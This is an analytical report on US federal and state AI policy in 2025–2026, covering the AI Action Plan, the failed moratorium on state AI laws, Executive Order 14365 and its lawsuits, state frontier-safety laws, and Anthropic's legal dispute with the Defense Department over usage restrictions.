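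The repeal removed the legal basis for the reporting duty. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version in 2024 but never finalized it. For the rest of 2025, no federal rule required a company to tell the government about its training runs, its safety tests or how it guarded its model weights. This changed little for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had already agreed to let the government test their models, but other developers could now keep their test results to themselves.

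Trump also ordered the White House budget office to revise two Biden memos on how agencies use and buy AI. The office issued new versions that spring, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's *What to Know About America's AI Action Plan* (2025). Agencies must still test AI systems before using them for decisions that could seriously affect people's rights or safety. So the administration kept some safeguards on the government's own use of AI while removing the main one on frontier developers.

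### Vance's speech in Paris

On February 11, 2025, Vance explained the new approach to foreign leaders and technology executives at a summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety, and that the AI future was "not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to the transcript in The Spectator's *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

Vance promised that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", that the administration would oppose excessive regulation, that AI would be free of ideological bias, and that it would serve American workers. He also advised governments to be suspicious when large, established companies ask for safety rules, as Andreessen had argued in his point about bootleggers. Vance was a venture capitalist before he entered politics, so he may have reached this view without Andreessen's influence.

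The Associated Press (2025) described Vance's speech as a rebuke to Europe and reported that the United States did not sign a joint statement backed by more than 60 nations. The refusal is weak evidence of hostility to safety, because Britain didn't sign either, and British officials complained that the text did too little on national security. Vance also said he was not dismissing all safety concerns, and the administration kept some of the government's safety work.

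### The AI Safety Institute gets a new name

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he said that censorship and regulation had been presented as national security measures for too long.

The Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute but kept much of its work. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reports that the centre would pay more attention to AI's commercial potential but would still evaluate systems for safety and vulnerabilities. It stayed within NIST, and its testing was to concentrate on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also became what NIST (2025) calls industry's "primary point of contact" in government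 for testing and research, and took on the job of resisting foreign rules that burden American companies.

Those jobs are awkward to combine because an office that defends companies abroad may find it harder to publish embarrassing results about them at home. The old institute had a milder form of this problem, since it could test a new model only if the company agreed.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, was not alarmed by the change. MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* presented it as a continuation of the institute's core mission. CAISI's later work mostly supports this view. In September 2025 it published a test of DeepSeek's models that covered security weaknesses as well as Chinese government talking points, and it continued testing Chinese models in 2026.

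### What companies and campaigners asked for

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what the AI Action Plan should contain. The comment period closed in mid-March with 8,755 responses, according to Mintz (2025).

OpenAI (2025) proposed that companies voluntarily work with a "reimagined" AI Safety Institute in return for federal protection from state laws on frontier safety, such as California's vetoed SB 1047. OpenAI said that state legislators had already introduced 781 AI bills that year. It also wanted the government to protect developers' ability to train models on copyrighted work, and warned that without this the race with China would be "effectively over".

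In *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) set out Andreessen Horowitz's position that the federal government, not the states, should lead in regulating the market for AI models, and that it should punish harmful uses of AI instead of regulating how companies build it. They pointed out that some start-ups have no lawyer on staff.

Google's priorities in its *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) included more energy, computing power for researchers, and export controls that were easier on American cloud companies. Google also agreed with OpenAI about state laws and copyright.

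Anthropic (2025) prioritized national security, asking the government to keep the AI Safety Institute, tighten chip controls and help laboratories protect themselves from spies. It reported that its latest model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had become better at helping with parts of biological weapons development. Anthropic thought the government should require developers to test for such dangers if there was evidence that they were critical. It did not ask for that requirement yet, and wanted officials to be able to gather the evidence first.

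Several groups that don't sell AI models also wrote in. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) asked for biosecurity testing of models and for the government to keep its framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA, which someone could use to build a dangerous virus. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wanted large research projects on making AI reliable and secure (IFP, 2025). ARI (2025) wanted powerful systems to be reliable and stay under human control.

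### What they got

The White House published the plan on July 23 at an event co-hosted by Sacks's podcast. Dean Ball did most of the staff drafting, according to Wikipedia's *AI Action Plan*. Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser, signed it. The plan did not include Ball's idea of private bodies that certify developers.

The table compares the main requests with the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). "Adopted" means that the plan has a matching recommendation, whether or not any agency carried it out.

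| Request | Who asked | What the plan contains | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government testing of models for weapons and hacking risks | OpenAI, Anthropic, Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, IFP | CAISI to test models in partnership with developers | Adopted |
| Checks on foreign models for back doors | OpenAI | CAISI to look for back doors and foreign influence | Adopted |
| Faster permits for data centres and power | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic | Exemptions from environmental review; use of federal land | Adopted |
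| Support for open models | Andreessen Horowitz | Measures to spread their use | Adopted |
| No rules on how companies build models | Andreessen Horowitz | No new duties on developers | Adopted |
| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security | A requirement for federally funded institutions | Adopted |
| Research on making AI reliable and controllable | IFP, ARI | A programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | Adopted |
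| Sharing of intelligence on threats | OpenAI, Anthropic | A new information-sharing centre | Adopted |
| Federal rules in place of state AI laws | OpenAI, Google, Andreessen Horowitz | Pressure on states through federal funding | Partly adopted |
| Tighter chip controls, including on the H20 | Anthropic | Better enforcement; nothing on the H20 | Partly adopted |
| A new institute to give start-ups computing power | Andreessen Horowitz | Continuation of an existing pilot scheme | Partly adopted |
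| 50 more gigawatts of power for AI by 2027 | Anthropic | Plans for the grid but no target | Partly adopted |
| Protection for training on copyrighted work | OpenAI, Google, Andreessen Horowitz | Nothing | Ignored |
| Legal protection for companies that join voluntary testing | OpenAI | Nothing | Ignored |
| Encouragement for companies to disclose how they test models | Anthropic | Nothing | Ignored |

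Safety groups did surprisingly well under an administration whose vice president had mocked hand-wringing about safety. Officials went further than Johns Hopkins had asked on DNA screening. They recommended requiring all institutions with federal research funding to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders and check customers, with government enforcement instead of reliance on promises. The screening framework came from Biden's AI executive order.

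ARI's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (MacKenzie) lists several of the group's proposals that appear in the plan, including preparation for AI incidents and research on understanding how models work. The plan's reason for that research is one safety campaigners could also give, that experts "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output".

But nobody who wanted a rule for AI companies got one. The safety requests that succeeded assigned work to government agencies or, in the case of DNA, placed a duty on research institutions. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, Anthropic praised the plan's testing and research measures but regretted that it had so little on transparency. By then Anthropic wanted the largest developers to be required to report publicly on their safety tests.

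Andreessen Horowitz's preference for punishing harmful uses of AI also fared worse than the table suggests. That approach depends on agencies enforcing existing laws, including the consumer protection laws that Ramaswamy and colleagues named. The plan instead directed the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces much of consumer law, to review the investigations it had begun under Biden and to seek changes to past orders that unduly burdened AI innovation. Developers therefore avoided new rules and might also face weaker enforcement of existing ones.

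Public Citizen, a consumer group, called Trump's AI action plan a "billion-dollar giveaway to Big Tech", according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out 'Winning the AI Race' action plan*. That fairly describes the plan's help with permits and data centres, but it overlooks the testing and biosecurity work.

On the day the AI Action Plan was launched, Trump signed three executive orders, on data centre permits, AI exports and ideological bias in models the government buys. Agencies had to act on those orders at once. No new order backed most of the plan's safety recommendations, so they depended more on each agency's budget and willingness to act.

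### Did the comments shape the plan?

If a recommendation in the plan matches a comment, that is only weak evidence that the comment caused it, because several people had often asked for the same thing. Anthropic wrote that many of the recommendations reflected its comment, and ARI pointed to its own proposals on some of the same subjects, including testing models for national security risks, but both organizations benefit from looking influential.

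Commenters also adapted to the administration. OpenAI began its comment by quoting Trump's order and Vance's speech, and Anthropic praised Trump's energy policy and his first-term chip controls. They may have asked for what they thought they could get. Vance had called for light regulation, unbiased AI and an American "gold standard" a month before the comments were due, and all three are in the plan.

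Some of the plan seems to have come from the administration's own politics. It called for NIST to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to managing AI risks, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had asked for in its comments. The comments don't include any requests executives made in private, and Sacks had little need to file one.

Still, the comparison makes it unlikely that the best-connected companies dictated the plan. If they had, it would probably have addressed copyright, which was worth a great deal to OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz. Trump did take their side on the issue in his launch speech, saying that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article or book their models learned from.

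Cases where companies wanted different things are more informative. OpenAI wanted to keep the diffusion rule's three tiers but move more countries into the top one, and Anthropic wanted to make part of the rule stricter. The administration instead dropped the rule, which Nvidia had publicly attacked. About a week before the White House published the plan, officials also agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 to China again, against Anthropic's advice. That decision, at least, was probably influenced more by Huang's meeting with Trump than by any of the 8,755 comments.

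## Why did Congress refuse to block state AI laws, and what did the White House do instead?

OpenAI, Google and Andreessen Horowitz had been worried about state legislation since 2024, when California's legislature passed a strict AI safety bill. They wanted federal rules to replace state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI laws. Three weeks later, the White House's AI Action Plan proposed only some financial pressure on the states.

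### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations, and it applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the model from theft and be able to shut it down completely. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a model that carried an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued violators.

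Andreessen Horowitz, Google, Meta and OpenAI all lobbied against the bill, and OpenAI argued that Congress should deal with the subject instead. Leading Democrats also opposed it. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed", and eight California Democrats in the House, including Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren of Silicon Valley, told Governor Gavin Newsom they would support a veto.

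The bill's supporters included Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who developed modern AI. Anthropic first asked for changes, and Wiener accepted several, dropping a proposed state agency and most of the attorney general's power to sue before harm occurred. Amodei then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

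Both houses passed SB 1047 by wide margins, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not a company was using its model for anything risky.

The industry had beaten a safety bill in a state that Democrats controlled before Trump returned to office. Newsom and the members of Congress had a reason to listen to the companies, since most of the leading ones are based in California. They may also have found their arguments persuasive.

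Newsom then asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047 and whose start-up, World Labs, had funding from Andreessen Horowitz. But the group's 2025 report favoured incident reporting, whistleblower protection and public disclosure of safety practices. Wiener used its recommendations in his next bill, SB 53.

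### The ten-year moratorium

In 2024 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, proposed a moratorium during which states could not enforce their AI laws. Cruz took up the idea at a Senate hearing in May 2025, where Altman told him it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium into Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill", a package of tax and spending cuts, which the House passed on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, later said she had not known about the moratorium and would have voted against the bill because of it, which would have been enough to defeat the bill.

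Republicans chose this bill because the Senate can pass a budget package with a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Byrd Rule keeps out provisions that are mainly about something other than the budget, so Cruz made the ban a condition of federal funding. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, states would have to observe the moratorium to remain eligible for additional money from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in 2021 to extend high-speed internet.

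Senators disagreed about how much money was at stake. Cruz said the condition applied only to states that took a share of a new $500 million fund. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, said the wording would let the Commerce Department take back money it had already promised from the $42.45 billion program, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Scraps AI Moratorium* (2025).

Sacks and Kratsios backed the moratorium, and it was the top priority of Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). But many Republicans opposed it for several reasons.

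Some opponents of the moratorium wanted to protect children. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who had sued a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium would let companies market dangerous products with impunity. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee shared that concern and also wanted to save her state's ELVIS Act. Nashville's music industry had campaigned for the law, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice.

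On June 27, seventeen Republican governors (2025) asked congressional leaders to remove the provision. They supported the rest of the bill and Trump's aim of American dominance in AI, but said Congress was stripping states of their power without a proper public debate. They cited Arkansas's ban on sexually explicit AI images of real people as an example of what states had done.

A third group distrusted large technology companies, partly because of how social media companies had handled political speech. Mike Davis, a conservative activist, called the moratorium an "AI amnesty" on Bannon's show. He also said he had texted Trump advising him to stay neutral, despite pressure from Sacks, Cruz and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Associated Press' *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025)).

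On the last weekend of June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a compromise five-year ban that would let states keep some laws on child safety and artists' voices. But critics pointed out that a state could lose even these laws if they placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). A law that forced chatbot companies to redesign their products for children might well have failed that test. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, a letter from 130 organisations criticising the final wording seems to have changed Blackburn's mind. She abandoned the deal on Monday night and joined Cantwell in proposing to delete the whole provision.

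In the Senate vote soon after 4 a.m. on July 1, only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who opposed Trump's whole package, voted to keep the moratorium.

Republican opposition was less complete than the 99–1 vote suggests. Cruz voted to delete the provision once he knew he would lose. Jim Steyer, who runs the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, said the moratorium had looked as if it might survive only hours earlier. Four Republicans were enough to kill it if all 47 Democrats were opposed. Blackburn and Susan Collins of Maine had sponsored the deletion, and Josh Hawley and Rand Paul had reportedly signed a letter against the moratorium, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*.

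Trump did little to save the compromise, though Cruz said the president had called it "a terrific agreement". The main bill passed the Senate only on Vance's tie-breaking vote, and Trump had much more to lose from its failure than from leaving state AI laws alone.

### A second attempt, in the defence bill

In November 2025 the White House and House Republicans tried to add a similar measure to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Trump wrote that without a single federal standard, China would "easily catch us in the AI race".

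The opposition was much the same. Governors Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, Spencer Cox of Utah and Ron DeSantis of Florida criticised the plan, according to Justin's *Republican Governors Criticize Trump Push to Ban State AI Rules*. More than 200 state legislators wrote against it, according to The Washington Stand, a Christian conservative news site. Hawley, Blackburn and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin resisted it in the Senate, and House Republicans dropped the idea, according to Fox News' *Artificial intelligence will be a 'fundamental infrastructure' for every company*.

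Neither attempt included federal safety rules to replace the state ones. For a Republican worried about chatbots and children, voting for the moratorium meant accepting no rules for several years in return for a promise that Congress would act later. Congress had failed for years to pass a children's online safety law, so Blackburn had good reason to doubt that promise.

### Executive Order 14365

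On December 11, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He could not cancel state laws himself, because only Congress, or an agency using a power Congress has given it, can override them. He instead told federal agencies to sue states, withhold money from them and look for existing powers that might override their laws.

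He gave Sacks a role in most of this work. The Justice Department was to consult Sacks on which state laws to challenge, and the Commerce Department was to consult him on which to list as "onerous". Sacks and Kratsios were also to write a proposal for Congress.

Trump ordered that the proposal for Congress not override state laws on child safety, data centres or the states' own use of AI. These exemptions apply only to that proposal, so the order does not stop the Justice Department from suing over a child safety law.

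The agencies have missed most of the deadlines, as the table shows.

| Step | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department task force to sue states | January 10, 2026 | Created on January 9; now part of a larger unit |
| Commerce Department list of onerous state laws | March 11, 2026 | Missed the deadline |
| Notice barring states on the list from leftover broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Partial notice in September; AI laws left for later |
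| Federal Trade Commission statement on state laws that change "truthful" AI output | March 11, 2026 | Draft put out for comment on July 1 |
| Federal Communications Commission inquiry into a national disclosure standard | 90 days after the Commerce list | Depends on the list |
| Proposal for Congress | None | Published March 20 |

Under the order, the task force can argue that existing federal regulations override a state's law. That argument is hard to make about frontier safety, because Trump had cancelled the main federal requirement, leaving little for a state law to conflict with.

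The trade commission's draft similarly says federal consumer protection law could override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which has opposed each of these steps, replied that the commission has no authority to do this, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A policy statement is only an agency's reading of the law, so a court would have to decide.

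### The lawsuits

On April 24, 2026, the Justice Department joined its first major case against a state AI law, a suit Musk's xAI had filed against Colorado two weeks earlier. The 2024 law required AI developers, and businesses using AI for decisions such as hiring, to guard against discrimination. The department argued that the law violated the constitutional right to equal protection because it pushed companies to discriminate and allowed them to do so for the sake of diversity (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*).

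Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI for the time being. On May 14, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mostly requires companies to tell people when they use AI. EPIC says the new law removed important safety and testing requirements. *AI Reporter* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Benesch, attributes the change to industry pressure and legal challenges. But Polis had asked for revisions when he signed the original law, and legislators had already postponed it once, so the lawsuit probably sped up a retreat that had already begun.

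In July, xAI sued Minnesota over its ban on AI tools that make realistic nude images of people, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department filed in support of xAI (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). On September 4, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law passed to sue. The company appealed (AI Challenge Watch, 2026, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*).

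Trump's order had singled out Colorado's law four months before xAI sued, which is a simpler explanation for that case than a favour to Musk, the largest donor of 2024. The Minnesota case is more awkward for the administration, because few voters want companies to be free to digitally undress strangers in photographs, and Trump had said he wanted to leave child safety laws alone.

Neither case concerned rules on catastrophic risk. But the order tells the Commerce Department to look for state laws that violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information, a provision that seems aimed at laws like SB 53. In autumn 2026 the Justice Department folded the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which also handles fraud and foreign misuse of AI. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) notes that the original unit had the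 narrower job of challenging state laws. The new one may have less time for that work.

### The broadband money

About $21 billion of the BEAD money is left over, partly because the administration pushed down the cost of building networks. Under Trump's order, states with onerous AI laws are to lose their share "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". This closely resembles the condition the Senate deleted five months earlier. House Democrats called the new condition "blatantly unlawful" because Congress had already set the money aside, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Roth* (2026). The Supreme Court generally expects Congress to state the conditions on grants to states clearly, and the 2021 law that created BEAD has no condition about AI.

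No state is known to have lost broadband money over an AI law. The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, which runs the program, keeps postponing the decision. In April, Lutnick promised guidance within about two months, and in June the agency's head, Arielle Roth, promised it would come during the summer. Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* that a bipartisan group of senators led by Collins and Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire was still asking for the guidance on September 30.

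The threat has still deterred state legislators. The agency's chief of staff said it would penalise only "a handful" of states, but legislators could not tell which bills would put their state among them. In Missouri, colleagues warned state senator Joe Nicola that his bill, which would always hold a person or company liable for harm caused by AI, could cost the state $900 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). Louisiana legislators stopped work on four bills after Governor Jeff Landry's office told them the White House was opposed. Landry had signed the governors' letter against the moratorium less than a year earlier.

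White House officials also intervened directly. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah and a former Google sales manager, sponsored HB 286, which would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and makers of popular chatbots to have a plan to protect children. On February 12 the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). In June, Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote.

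The White House has had more success with Republican states than with Democratic ones. Republican legislators care more about Trump's opinion, and many of their bills were at an early stage, when a warning could stop them quietly. California and New York, by contrast, had already passed their frontier AI laws by the end of 2025.

### The state laws that passed anyway

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Unlike SB 1047, it does not ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models or require developers to be able to shut a model down. Legislators also dropped a requirement for independent audits in response to opposition.

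New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on December 19, eight days after Trump's order, on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. They dropped its ban on unreasonably risky models and cut the maximum fines by 90%, but kept its shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Companies lost some of these gains in Illinois, where the governor signed SB 315 in July 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require large frontier developers to hire independent auditors every year, starting in 2028. California passed its own law on AI auditors in September 2026. Trump's threats did not prevent either law. In Connecticut, Governor Ned Lamont signed a broad AI law even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade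 group, had asked him to veto it.

All these frontier laws are much weaker than SB 1047. Lobbying in state capitals has removed more safety requirements from them than the Justice Department has. That lobbying began before Trump signed his order.

### Congress in 2026 and after the midterms

The White House published its proposal for Congress on March 20, 2026, calling for a "minimally burdensome national standard". EPIC called it "light on protection", while the trade group CCIA welcomed it. CCIA's chief economist had estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends on his assumption about how much state laws slow adoption.

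In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a different bargain. Their draft would have overridden state laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), but it also included federal requirements for large developers, such as risk-management plans, incident reports and audits. A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, opposed the three-year freeze. They expected companies to use it in court against a wide range of state laws.

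Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The bill would bar states from adding new duties for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States could still protect children and regulate businesses that use AI.

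On November 3 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and on November 19 Trahan announced a major change to the bill, which would now let states keep any rule stricter than the federal one. For example, if Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline. Under the July version, the federal deadline might have replaced it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarises Politico's reporting that Obernolte has not agreed to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. She also wants to add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors.

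A federal floor would give companies little of what they have lobbied for since 2024, because they would still have to follow the strictest state. At a debate on December 1, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said a "harmonized national approach" was what mattered. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, answered that Congress could get one by matching the strongest state protections (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That would remove most of the conflict between states, but it would also apply nationwide the kind of strict rules the industry has spent two years trying to avoid.

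Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. To pass federal minimum standards for AI, they would need at least four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override his veto. The industry is in no better position, because it now needs Democratic votes for any law that overrides state AI laws.

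State legislatures may act first. Democrats won six more governorships in November, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. Fiefia, whose bill died in the Utah Senate, plans to introduce it again next session as a member of that chamber.

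## What happened when an AI company fell out with the administration?

Anthropic has opposed the Trump administration more openly than any other large AI developer. It endorsed California's SB 53, lobbied against the moratorium on state laws, and has given money to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Campaigning for regulation could also help it compete with OpenAI, Google and xAI, since rules that Anthropic can easily follow may cost a rival more, and a reputation for caution probably helps it win cautious customers. In October 2025 Sacks accused the company of using fear as a business tactic. Four months later, Trump and his defense secretary tried to stop every federal agency and defence contractor from dealing with it.

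### Sacks and Clark

On October 13, 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay urging people not to play down how disruptive AI could be. He called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", according to Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*. He also wanted AI companies to be open about what they are building and to listen to people's concerns, 404 Media reported.

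Sacks replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

The post gave no evidence. Sacks's other complaints about the company were mostly political. He objected that Amodei had gone to the World Economic Forum in Davos instead of Trump's inauguration, that Anthropic had hired Biden officials such as Ben Buchanan, and that it had ties to Open Philanthropy. He did not mention that in 2024 Amodei had called Trump a "feudal warlord" and urged associates to vote for Harris. These facts show that Anthropic was not on Trump's side, but they don't show that it sought rules to shut out its competitors.

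Anthropic supported some state regulation, but the claim that it was "principally responsible" is hard to defend. State legislators had introduced hundreds of AI bills by March 2025, and parents, musicians and civil rights groups had their own reasons for wanting many of them.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei published a longer reply. He praised a recent remark by Vance about AI, said start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and pointed out that SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its main requirements.

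That is a good answer on start-ups, but it does not rule out a commercial motive, because Anthropic's main rivals are large companies too. Albergotti (2025) wrote in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that it is convenient for accelerationists to call safety talk just a commercial tactic. Amodei co-wrote a well-known paper on AI accidents in 2016, five years before he helped found Anthropic, so his concern at least began before the company did.

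Sacks's attack did not cost Anthropic its federal customers that autumn. The Pentagon was trying to buy more from it.

### The disputed contract terms

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. The Defense Department, which Trump renamed the Department of War in September 2025, gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. These details come from Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

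The government's version of Claude came with looser terms than the public one. The terms allowed officials to use it to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine picks a target and attacks it without a human decision. Once Anthropic had delivered a model, it had no technical means of enforcing these limits. It could not see what officials typed or switch the model off.

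In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's new AI platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put such a clause in every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons.

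Amodei argued to the department that Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone, and that AI made it possible to spy on Americans in ways existing law did not anticipate. He repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers if it wanted to.

The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans" and did not want autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to WFMD. If so, the limits would have restricted the department little. It objected to a company setting them at all. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

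Emil Michael, the former Uber executive who led the talks for the department, said he was worried because Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), citing press reports in the court record, identifies the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that he had no objection to that use.

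Michael's first point was fair, because a commander cannot phone a supplier in the middle of a battle. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military decisions beyond its two limits.

### The ultimatum

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to the undisputed account of Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for companies tied to foreign adversaries. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

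These threats contradict each other. Invoking the Defense Production Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security, while the other label would have treated it as a danger.

On February 26 Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before Hegseth's deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and barred anyone doing business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even unrelated work.

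Afterwards, Michael wrote a four-page justification dated March 2, the next business day, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. In the memo, Michael described Anthropic as "hostile" and complained about its behaviour "through the press". On March 4 he emailed Amodei about the latest draft of the contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts on March 9. The older law, Section 3252 of Title 10, covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, while the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt its use.

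| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 | 2018 supply chain act |
| Early ruling | March 26: Lin blocks the measures for the time being | April 8: judges refuse to suspend the designation |
| Final ruling | August 27: Anthropic wins | September 25: the department wins, 2–1 |
| Effect in December 2026 | Permanent injunction against the designation and the government-wide ban | Department can keep Claude out of its systems and contract work |
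| Next step | Government's appeal against the March order was on hold in August | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

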